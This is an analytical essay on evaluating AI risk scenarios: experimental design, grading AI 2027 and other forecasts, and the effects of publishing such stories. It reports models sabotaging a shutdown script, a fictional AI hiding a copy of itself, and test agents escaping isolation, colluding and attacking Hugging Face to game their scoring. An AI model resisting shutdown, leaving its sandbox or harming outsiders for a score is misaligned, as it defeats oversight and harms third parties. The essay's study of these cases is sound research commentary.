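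A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers excitedly collected such moments but rarely counted how often the animals produced meaningless combinations. The famous 16-sign sentence by Nim, the psychologist Herbert Terrace's chimpanzee, was a repeated demand for an orange. When Terrace later went through recordings of Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

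Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in AI research. Many people have repeated the story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a visual puzzle, but fewer mention that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In another study, researchers instructed or trained models to give wrong answers, then presented the results as a warning that models may hide their abilities, though the results are equally compatible with models doing what they are told.

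They blame researchers' genuine concern about powerful AI, and a small, close-knit community in which many people believe AGI is near. They don't claim that reading scenarios causes the problem. But a vivid scenario could plausibly make it worse, because researchers who have read it will already have an idea of what a frightening result looks like.

They ask researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs and to compare it with a condition in which the supposed cause is absent. Researchers should also try the same conflict in a harmless story. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying a shutdown command may waver just as much when it is told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better. Researchers should vary how directly they suggest the bad behaviour, and should say that a model "pretends" or "wants" something only after ruling out simpler descriptions.

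Graham and colleagues recount an experiment in which models solving problems often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda later ran a control in which the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority, and the sabotage largely disappeared. Ambiguous instructions therefore explained most of the behavior that had looked like a will to survive.

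Some researchers reply that one example is enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous, and that waiting for perfect experiments could take too long. Summerfield and colleagues accept that early warnings are sometimes justified. But a single example can't show how often the behaviour will recur, or whether the model would do it without encouragement. People can also take precautions on weak evidence without calling it strong. The critique covers research up to mid-2025, before the incidents of 2026, and Summerfield and colleagues say that some of the work they discuss already had good controls.

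### Designing a test

An author can use the same approach on a scenario, such as the story of Heron, the fictional machine that hid a copy of itself in a hospital to avoid being switched off.

1. **Name the assumption.** Write it as one sentence without the story: "An agent trained to finish tasks will block a shutdown that interrupts its task, even after clear instructions that shutdown takes priority." The hospital and the hidden copy are no longer needed.
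2. **Find a present system in which it could fail.** A language-model agent that is solving mathematics problems and can edit its own shutdown script would do. The agent has to be able both to comply and to resist. If it can't find the script, its obedience is no evidence either way.
3. **Add a control.** In half of the runs, replace the shutdown with a harmless interruption, such as an instruction to move to another set of problems. If the agent blocks both equally often, it probably has trouble with interruptions in general.
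4. **State in advance what result would count against the assumption.** The author might decide that it fails if the agent blocks shutdown less than five percentage points more often than it blocks the harmless interruption. If both rates are near 10%, chance alone could easily produce a gap of eight points with 100 runs of each kind, so the test would be too small. With 1,000 runs of each, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2.6 points.
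5. **Repeat the test on other systems.** Include models trained in different ways, and publish the results that go against the story as well as those that support it.

If the assumption fails, the author should remove it from the story or explain why Heron would differ from the systems tested. For example, Heron might have learned mainly from reward, whereas the tested models learned mostly from human writing. That would be a new assumption, which researchers could test by comparing existing agents trained in those two ways. If no present system could disprove an assumption, the author should keep the label "dependent on an unbuilt design" and not cite experiments to support it.

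## Checking scenarios against what happened

Researchers can test one of a story's assumptions by experiment, as in the example of Heron and the shutdown command. Many scenarios also contain dates and figures, which readers can check just by waiting. The results are still easy to misread, because the person grading a scenario usually decides which claims to count, how to treat near misses, and what to compare the claims with.

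### Fixing the claims in advance

A grader who chooses which claims to check after the outcomes are known will tend to pick the memorable ones, which are often those that came true. Listing the claims when the scenario is published is safer. Each claim needs a date, a source that will settle it, and a result that would make it wrong.

Someone other than the author can make a prediction precise enough to check. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 without saying exactly what would count. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* set out a more precise version and gave it a probability of about 6%. It also criticized Anthropic for not making intermediate predictions, which would have let readers see before the final date if events were departing from the forecast.

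The list should also include the events that would cancel each claim. If a story describes what happens when governments do nothing, and a government then closes the largest AI company, nobody can fairly grade the later chapters.

Graders should score a scenario's numerical predictions separately from the events it predicts. A numerical prediction can be partly right, as when a company's revenue reaches 80% of the predicted figure, but an event such as a government taking over the country's AI laboratories either happens or doesn't. If graders average the two, ten accurate figures can give a scenario a high score even though its central event never happened.

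The last thing to settle is a baseline, a simple prediction that anyone could have made without the scenario. Suppose that a test score stood at 20 and had risen by 30 points in the previous year. Extending the line gives 50 a year later. The scenario's author predicts 80, and the score reaches 59. The author missed by 21 points and the straight line by only 9. Forecasters often express this as

skill = 1 − (forecast's error / baseline's error),

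where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative number is worse. The author's skill is 1 − 21/9, or about −1.3.

### The pace calculation

The same numbers look better if the grader compares the pace of events with the pace in the story. The author predicted a rise of 60 points, from 20 to 80, and the actual rise was 39, so events moved at 39/60, or 65%, of the predicted pace. If everything continued at that pace, an event due after 24 months would take 24/0.65, or about 37 months.

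The calculation is useful because it turns a missed date into a revised one, but it assumes, among other things, that equal steps are equally hard. For a quantity that grows by doubling, the grader should therefore count doublings. If the author predicts that a time horizon will grow from 15 minutes to four hours, and it reaches only one hour by the predicted date, it has made two of the four predicted doublings, so the pace is 50%. Counting minutes would give 45/225, or 20%.

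The calculation also assumes that the rest of the scenario will run at the same speed as the beginning. Suppose the 24 months consist of 18 months of ordinary progress and six months in which machines take over the research. If only the ordinary part runs at 65% of the predicted speed, it takes about 28 months, and the event happens after about 34. If machines never take over the research, the event may never happen, and the early score can't be used to predict that.

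### AI 2027 in its first year

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the group's own scenario with what had happened. Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the narrative predictions were on schedule.

The 65% depends on how the authors averaged the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which the authors considered less informative than what AI systems could do with it. They therefore averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors gave a sensible reason for choosing the less flattering method, though fixing the method in April 2025 would have left less room for doubt.

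Individual results varied far more than the average suggests. The authors expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain 19% as large as predicted. A prediction of no change would have missed by 2.5 points, compared with the authors' 10.5. Their revenue prediction was much better than a prediction of no change. They expected the leading company to be earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI was earning about $20 billion, up from about $5.5 billion a year earlier.

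METR's time horizon was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical April 2025 model run in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. It was advancing at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the project's website, which no run of the model had produced. The first comparison is a fairer test of the model, but the second better tests what the public saw.

The most disputed grade was for "uplift", or how much AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast and that the authors had scored it at only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the score was low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025.

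To take an invented example, suppose the authors expected AI to multiply the speed of research by 1.3 at the start of the year and by 1.6 at the end. They later decide that the true starting figure was 1.15, and that it has reached 1.35. Measured from the original starting point, it has risen by 0.05 out of an expected 0.3, or 17%. Measured from the corrected one, it has risen by 0.2, or 67%. The low score means that the world was further behind the scenario than the authors had thought when they published it, though they are right that it doesn't mean research was speeding up at a sixth of the expected rate. Uplift is also the only one of these figures that nobody can observe directly, so the authors were comparing one of their own estimates with another.

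Grading the narrative takes even more judgement. The authors admit that their account of how companies train models was easy to get right, since it was already true when they wrote it. They had put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now estimate the gap at zero to two months. A reader asked how they could grade this without naming the leading company. The authors had also predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". They listed this as a possible counterexample but didn't decide whether it counted, because their prediction had excluded behaviour that users encouraged, and users had encouraged some of this.

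*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review from that autumn, was more favorable. It found that events were only about a month behind the scenario, with nearly everything predicted for August done by the end of September. But falling one month behind in five means that events are moving at 80% of the predicted pace, and a reader pointed out that at this pace the events predicted for January 2027 would happen around June.

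A commenter on Second Thoughts objected that correctly predicting ordinary progress up to early 2027 is weak evidence for the sudden leap that follows, in which AI takes over most office work. For the same reason, the 65% is not the probability that the rest will happen.

### The second grading

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story again and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the story's pace, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. Kokotajlo used "about 75%" for his own forecast. At that pace, an "Automated Coder" would arrive in mid-2027. The project defines this as an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lose all its human programmers.

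Some of the improvement may come from changes to the list of predictions. The authors removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it makes the two scores hard to compare, and judging how good the forecast was requires the expired predictions too.

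Some predictions in AI 2027 clearly failed, the authors reported. In its mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority. As far as they could tell, this hadn't happened. They had expected Chinese models to be about six months behind the best American ones, and the gap was about seven. They had also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled staff, but doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level if the attackers included AI agents. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would worry about AI.

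Kokotajlo and Lifland deserve credit for publishing these misses along with a spreadsheet of their estimates. But they chose the claims, measures and weights themselves, and their reputations were at stake. An independent grader using a list fixed in April 2025 would give a more reliable score.

### Revisions in both directions

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland, at different times, thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The earliest entries are rough because they were inferred from other forecasts.

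| When they made the estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Several newspapers reported the last change as if the authors had once been sure of 2027. Some compared the year previously given as most likely with the new median, which made the change look bigger than it was.

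The dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had released a new version of its tests, and new models had kept up the faster trend. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, a judgement based on how much a new Claude model had impressed him rather than on a measurement. In August the dates moved slightly earlier once more. Three estimation methods had given similar answers, though the forecasters acknowledged that they might unconsciously have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing beliefs.

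The largest change came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal research. Its main measurement, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of a general capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

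Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would be without it. On that measure, the world was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. This is roughly an AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers. They put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They wrote the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

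"Five months ahead" and "75% of the pace" are compatible, because the first describes one quantity at one company and the second averages many quantities. But the new figure is for uplift, which had scored 17% in February. Graders should therefore be slow to treat any score on an unobservable quantity, good or poor, as settled.

The surprise should reduce confidence in the old model, which gave the November result a 4% chance. If a reader had trusted it and a rival model equally, and the rival had given the result a 20% chance, the reader should now give the rival a weight of 0.20/(0.20 + 0.04), or 83%. The adjustment should be smaller because the result is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

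Others were more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought some people were overreacting to evidence they could have acted on months earlier.

Forecasters can reasonably move a date earlier at one time and later at another. A forecaster who already knows that their estimate will be earlier next year should make it earlier now, so the changes in a good series of estimates are hard to predict. But a median that moves by several years in under a year is a reason to distrust any narrow range around it.

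The forecasts have also become harder to grade. Since August 2026 they have been conditional on development going as fast as is technically possible. If companies pause and the predicted events don't happen in 2027, readers won't know whether the forecast was wrong or the pause prevented them. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

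### Two earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo published an earlier year-by-year scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like," in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that someone who missed the date could take it for a slightly garbled history of the following years. He also pointed out some errors. The scenario predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that an AI would learn to play the negotiation game Diplomacy well in 2025, but both happened in 2022. A predicted surge of AI propaganda didn't appear, and Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that such propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

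In the first two errors, events came sooner than the story predicted. The third error was about how people would respond to a technology. AI 2027 made the same kind of error in its predictions about Chinese policy and public concern. Alexander helped write AI 2027, so his praise is not independent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. A scorecard from mid-2026 sorted eight of his predictions:

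- Three were on track: models that outdo college graduates at knowledge work, steady growth in computing power and algorithms, and an enormous rise in investment.
- One was wrong. He had expected openly available models to fade, but they were only about three to six months behind the best private ones.
- Two were still open: AGI by 2027, and a formal US government project to build it.
- It was too early to grade two, an intelligence explosion and a decisive military or economic advantage from superintelligence.

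The grader said beforehand what would change each verdict. For example, the verdict on the prediction that open models would "fade" would go from "wrong" back to "open" if the gap between open and private models grew beyond about 18 months for two generations in a row. One reader thought this prediction was a miss but not a clear one, because investors still expected private models to keep an advantage. The reader and the grader interpreted "fade" differently. The grader also conceded that the most concrete claims are the easiest to grade, so a scorecard is least informative about the strategic claims that may matter most. All the successful predictions here come from the part of the argument that extends existing trends.

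### Did forecasters expect too little?

Panels of forecasters have often underestimated how well AI systems would score on tests. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict progress on several of them. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to reach about 13% by June 2022, and it reached 50%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 2%, and AI experts put it at about 9%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025.

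The November findings surprised specialists too. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In an earlier METR pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters gave a threefold acceleration about a 20% chance, even if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. They have not been proved wrong, because the best estimate is still a twofold acceleration.

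The errors don't all go the same way. Steinhardt's forecasters overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberate attempts to fool them. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress, so they were not an expert panel.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
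| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three went up. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, averages the squared gaps between each probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1. Lower is better. The score here is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3, or 0.26. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the median forecast, though three questions are too few to judge anyone.

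There is good evidence that panels underestimated progress on tests, especially in mathematics. This doesn't mean they underestimated everything that goes into a scenario, such as how governments and the public would react.

### The longer record

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright reported that a panel had judged fewer than half of them to have arrived on time. The share was about 80% in computing and communications but below half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to computing's long, steady trends in cost and performance. The overall result is poor, since most of a list labelled "very likely" should come true.

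Kahn and Wiener did well on cheaper and more widespread machines, not on more intelligent ones, so the 80% doesn't show that forecasts about AI are reliable. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He was wrong, and Good's forecast for the twentieth century also failed.

Estimates of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy vary widely with the grader. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he made many predictions for 2009. He later reviewed 147 of his predictions and counted 127, or 86%, as entirely or essentially correct. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, reported that about 42% of volunteers' ratings of the 2009 predictions were "true" or "weakly true", which he thought was quite good for forecasts made ten years ahead. Volunteers later rated most of the book's predictions for 2019 false.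 The programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed several futurists in 2022, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. These graders used different lists and standards, so anyone quoting a figure should say whose it is.

Even when the grading is fair, the record can be distorted if people grade only the scenarios they remember. Suppose a thousand writers each make ten predictions, each with an even chance of coming true. About 11 of the writers will get at least nine right by luck alone, and readers will remember those 11. "What 2026 Looks Like" has this problem, since people still discuss it partly because it did well. A fair test would collect every detailed AI scenario from 2021, including those that nobody remembers.

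A track record is more informative when the forecasters weren't chosen for being right. Also in 2022, Arb Research scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were known for their novels rather than their accuracy. Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the work, concluded that the record of futurists seemed "fine", but Luu thought he was too generous. Luke Muehlhauser had found in 2019 that most old long-range forecasts were too vague to grade and rarely came with probabilities. Past forecasts therefore offer only limited evidence for or against speculation.

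### What survived the arrival of language models

Many older scenarios about superintelligence had no dates, but language models have since tested some of their assumptions, and several have done badly. Writers used to discuss at length whether people could keep a powerful AI in a "box", cut off from the outside world, and whether it could talk its way out. Companies instead connected their models to the internet and offered them to hundreds of millions of users. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single small project might suddenly outgrow everyone else. So far, several rival companies have made steady progress at enormous expense, which is closer to what Hanson expected, though this could still change and Byrnes expects that it will.

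Good's feedback loop has matched events more closely. METR's findings at Anthropic are the first substantial evidence that AI is speeding up the development of better AI. But human researchers still direct the work there, whereas Good imagined machines that designed their successors themselves.

Developments in AI have hardly affected purely conditional arguments. An argument about what an AIXI-like agent would do with its reward signal is as sound or unsound as it was in 2011, because language models are not agents of that kind. It remains unrefuted partly because nothing has tested it, so the lack of a refutation is not evidence that it is right.

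### Did early writers expect machines to misunderstand us?

In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of the review of computing papers) started a long dispute about one of the older arguments, made by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others, that human values would be hard to specify. In an essay from 2007, Yudkowsky imagined asking a wish-granting machine to get your mother out of a burning building. The machine blows up the building, and her body flies out. You could add a condition to the wish, but there would always be another you had forgotten.

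Barnett observed that when someone describes such a plan to GPT-4, its response is that the plan is terrible, for the reasons an ordinary person would give. Engineers could use such responses as a rough specification of what people value. He concluded that specifying human values had turned out easier than the early writers had suggested, and that they should say so. He explicitly denied saying that those writers thought AI wouldn't understand us, though people often summarise his claim that way. He also didn't claim that anyone had solved the problem of making an AI act on those values.

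Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand people well, and that the difficulty was making it care. The texts support them. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that a machine told to make people happy might know that its programmers hadn't meant it to put electrodes in people's brains, and do it anyway, because its goal was what they had written.

The texts also partly support Barnett. Bostrom worried that programmers would have to give a machine its goal while it was still too simple to grasp human values, and that once it could grasp them, it might resist having its goal changed. But language models could discuss human values in detail while they were still too weak to resist anyone. Engineers can therefore use an ability that the early writers didn't plan for.

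Its value depends on whether the judgements stay reliable when a powerful machine searches for plans that score well. Suppose a model judges plans correctly except for one in 10,000, a terrible plan that it rates as excellent. A person who asks about a single plan has a 0.01% chance of encountering this mistake. A machine that searches 100,000 independent plans for the highest score will find at least one such mistake with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A model that judges plans well enough for conversation may therefore be a poor target for a strong optimiser. Barnett could answer that the model's judgement will improve as the optimiser does, but nobody yet knows which will improve faster.

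Both sides have a point because the early argument contained two claims. The first, that people would struggle to obtain a usable description of human values, looks weaker than it did. The second was that a machine could understand such a description without being guided by it, and what a model says in conversation is not evidence for or against that. Labelling the two claims separately in 2014 would have prevented much of the disagreement.

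### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security test broke into Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models. METR published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that a large number of agents had communicated with one another when they were supposed to be isolated, and many had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

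The investigation confirms that existing agents can get out of an environment their makers believe is closed, cooperate without permission, and harm outsiders while pursuing a task, all of which sceptics used to call far-fetched. It also fits a modest version of instrumental convergence, since the agents took an unwanted step that was useful for doing well on a test.

The incident doesn't confirm that the agents wanted power or survival, or that they had any plan beyond the test. People discovered the attack and stopped it, so it is not an example of machines permanently escaping human control. The agents were language models, so the incident is weak evidence about machines that compute in a different way. They were also being tested on their hacking ability, which is unlike ordinary work. Summerfield and colleagues' warnings about single examples and about reading motives into AI systems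 also apply, since METR inferred the agents' motives from their behaviour and written reasoning.

An author who described such a break-in in 2024 could fairly count it as a correct prediction. If the same story ended with machines ruling the world, the author would still have to argue for everything after the break-in.

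## Weighing the effects of publishing a scenario

A scenario can affect people whether or not it comes true. An accurate one might frighten governments into a race, and one that turns out to be wrong might still persuade somebody to take a useful precaution. Authors deciding whether to publish therefore have to consider who will read the story and what those readers will do, as well as how likely it is to be right.

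### Attention to present harms

Critics often argue that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, gives examples of those risks in his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. In Amazon warehouses, handheld devices dictate workers' movements and monitor their bathroom breaks. Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them out. He says that people like these rarely feature in discussions of AI ethics.

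Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such stories make people care less about present problems. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, each with a short introduction. Another read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

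People who had read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In every group in the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes.

One result came close to supporting the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correcting for the number of hypotheses, Hoes and Gilardi got a P value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But in the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher. The uncorrected P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.18 to +0.40, so a real fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

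The participants read headlines, not long stories, and they could rate every danger as serious, but foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time for debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction argument but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Hoes was also more cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement than in her paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

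There is less evidence on legislation and money. O'Sullivan points to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentions civil rights, labour and discrimination but places its strongest obligations on companies that train very large models. A critic could cite the same order as proof that officials were able to address both subjects. Neither side can show what the order would have contained if nobody had talked about extinction.

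The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. The second grant was almost four times as large per year and came shortly after a spring in which extinction warnings were in the news. A single grant can't settle whether the warnings diverted money from such campaigns, because it might have been even larger without them. A better test would compare budgets and parliamentary time across many countries that differ widely in how much they publicly discuss superintelligence.

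Stories about extinction may also be less gripping than either side assumes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is closer to home, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. An author who wants to move the public might therefore do better with a story about layoffs in the near future.

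### Readers in government

Showing that a scenario changed policy requires evidence that an official read it, that it changed the official's mind, and that the official then did something they would not otherwise have done. For AI 2027, there is good evidence only that an official read it.

Rodriguez says that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario within its first few weeks. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Ross Douthat (2025) interviewed Vance in Rome that May, soon after interviewing Kokotajlo. Vance said that he worried about these things and had read Kokotajlo's paper.

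A decision that followed is much harder to find. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026), published more than a year later, reported that it wasn't clear how Vance's views might become policy. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (September 2026) contrasted his unease about some uses of AI with the administration's support for deregulation and new data centres. A vice president can find a story alarming while his government does the opposite of what the story was meant to encourage.

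Congress also became more interested in the subject soon after AI 2027 appeared. *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* (Abby Babby, 2025) describes a House committee hearing that June at which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi announced that he was working on an "AGI Safety Act" that would require AI to be aligned with human values. He illustrated the danger with a clip from the *Matrix* films in which Neo fights an army of Agent Smiths. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that he and Representative John Moolenaar also introduced a bill that month to stop the US government from using Chinese AI models. AI 2027 may have contributed to this interest, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did, and none of this connects it to a particular law, order or budget.

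### The Citrini scenario and the stock market

Markets react faster than governments, so an effect might be easier to find there. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo dated June 2028. According to Fintool's *A Viral Doomsday Scenario Sent Software Stocks Plunging* (2026), in the memo AI agents put millions of office workers out of a job, unemployment reaches 10.2% and the stock market falls 38%. The machines are very capable, but they don't take control of anything.

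The next day the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones 1.7%, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). TheStreet Pro called the memo the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was more careful, saying this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

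There were other causes to choose from. On Friday the Supreme Court had ruled against President Trump's tariffs, and he announced a new 10% tariff, which he raised to 15% on Saturday. Reuters' *Wall Street ends sharply lower amid AI displacement fears* attributed Monday's fall both to the consequences of that ruling and to continuing fears about AI. Some of the largest falls also had explanations of their own:

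- IBM lost 13.1%. *Stock Market Update* reported that investors were reacting to news that Anthropic's Claude could help to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old programming language.
- The security company CrowdStrike lost 9.8%. An Associated Press report carried by PBS said that a new Anthropic tool for finding weaknesses in software had been hurting cybersecurity stocks.

Investors had been selling such companies for weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February, also because of fears about AI. Edwards (2026) noted in *Friday the 13th brings global selloff in stocks and gold* that the index's software sector was already down 27%. The 12 February fall happened without a memo and was larger than the one eleven days later, which is a good reason to doubt that the memo was necessary for the later fall.

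The case that the memo caused losses is stronger for a few companies. American Express fell 7.2%, which Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) linked to research warning of widespread job losses. Many of the companies named in the memo also fell sharply, according to Small (2026) in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, though he includes IBM among them. The memo had been public since Sunday, yet the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose before it slid, according to Sosnick (2026) in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*. That could mean the memo mattered little, or that traders passed it around during the morning.

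An analyst could test this by comparing companies the memo named with similar ones it didn't. If, to use invented figures, the named companies fell by 8% on average and the others by 6%, being named would account for about two points of the drop. The memo's full effect could be larger, because readers might have applied the same reasoning to the unnamed companies and sold those too.

The memo probably hurt some stocks, but the evidence that it moved the whole market is weak. A fall in prices also does not show that investors believed the story, because a trader who thinks it absurd may still sell if she expects other people to panic. Citrini had said clearly that the memo was not a prediction, but that may have done nothing to stop such traders from selling.

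### When one future crowds out the others

O'Sullivan's larger complaint is that years of speculation make superintelligence sound inevitable, and that this helps to bring it about. Investors put money into large language models because AGI seems near. Researchers join the companies that have the money, and governments hold back from regulating because they fear handicapping their own industry. Meanwhile, in his words, "alternative approaches to AI starve". The prediction may then come true because it attracted resources rather than because it was accurate to begin with.

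O'Sullivan thinks the people who give the warnings often gain the most from them. An executive who says that the machine could destroy humanity, and that somebody will build it anyway, can present his own company as the responsible guardian. O'Sullivan also thinks these people benefit when the predicted date of human-level AI keeps receding. A date that is always a couple of decades away is close enough to justify investment now but too distant for anyone to have to answer for it.

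His alternatives include the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada and Te Mana Raraunga in New Zealand, which insist that projects using Indigenous communities' data be accountable to those communities. They also include rules that unions have negotiated for software that manages workers, and modest, locally run systems for health care, farming and teaching in poorer countries.

Cole Donovan, a former White House science official, argues in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months* (2025) that a failed prediction can do harm. He says some enthusiasts want society to bet on superintelligence because they expect it to solve problems such as climate change. If superintelligence doesn't arrive, governments may already have cut climate monitoring and education, and talented people will have gone elsewhere. He would rather fund specialised tools that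 have already proved useful in science.

This critique describes a real danger, and the founders who were inspired by warnings about superintelligence are evidence for part of it. But O'Sullivan doesn't measure how much funding the alternatives lost, or how much of that loss was due to stories. Companies also invest in language models because customers pay for them. And he is mostly criticising executives who say that nothing can stop the technology, so his argument has less force against an author who says that people could and should stop it.

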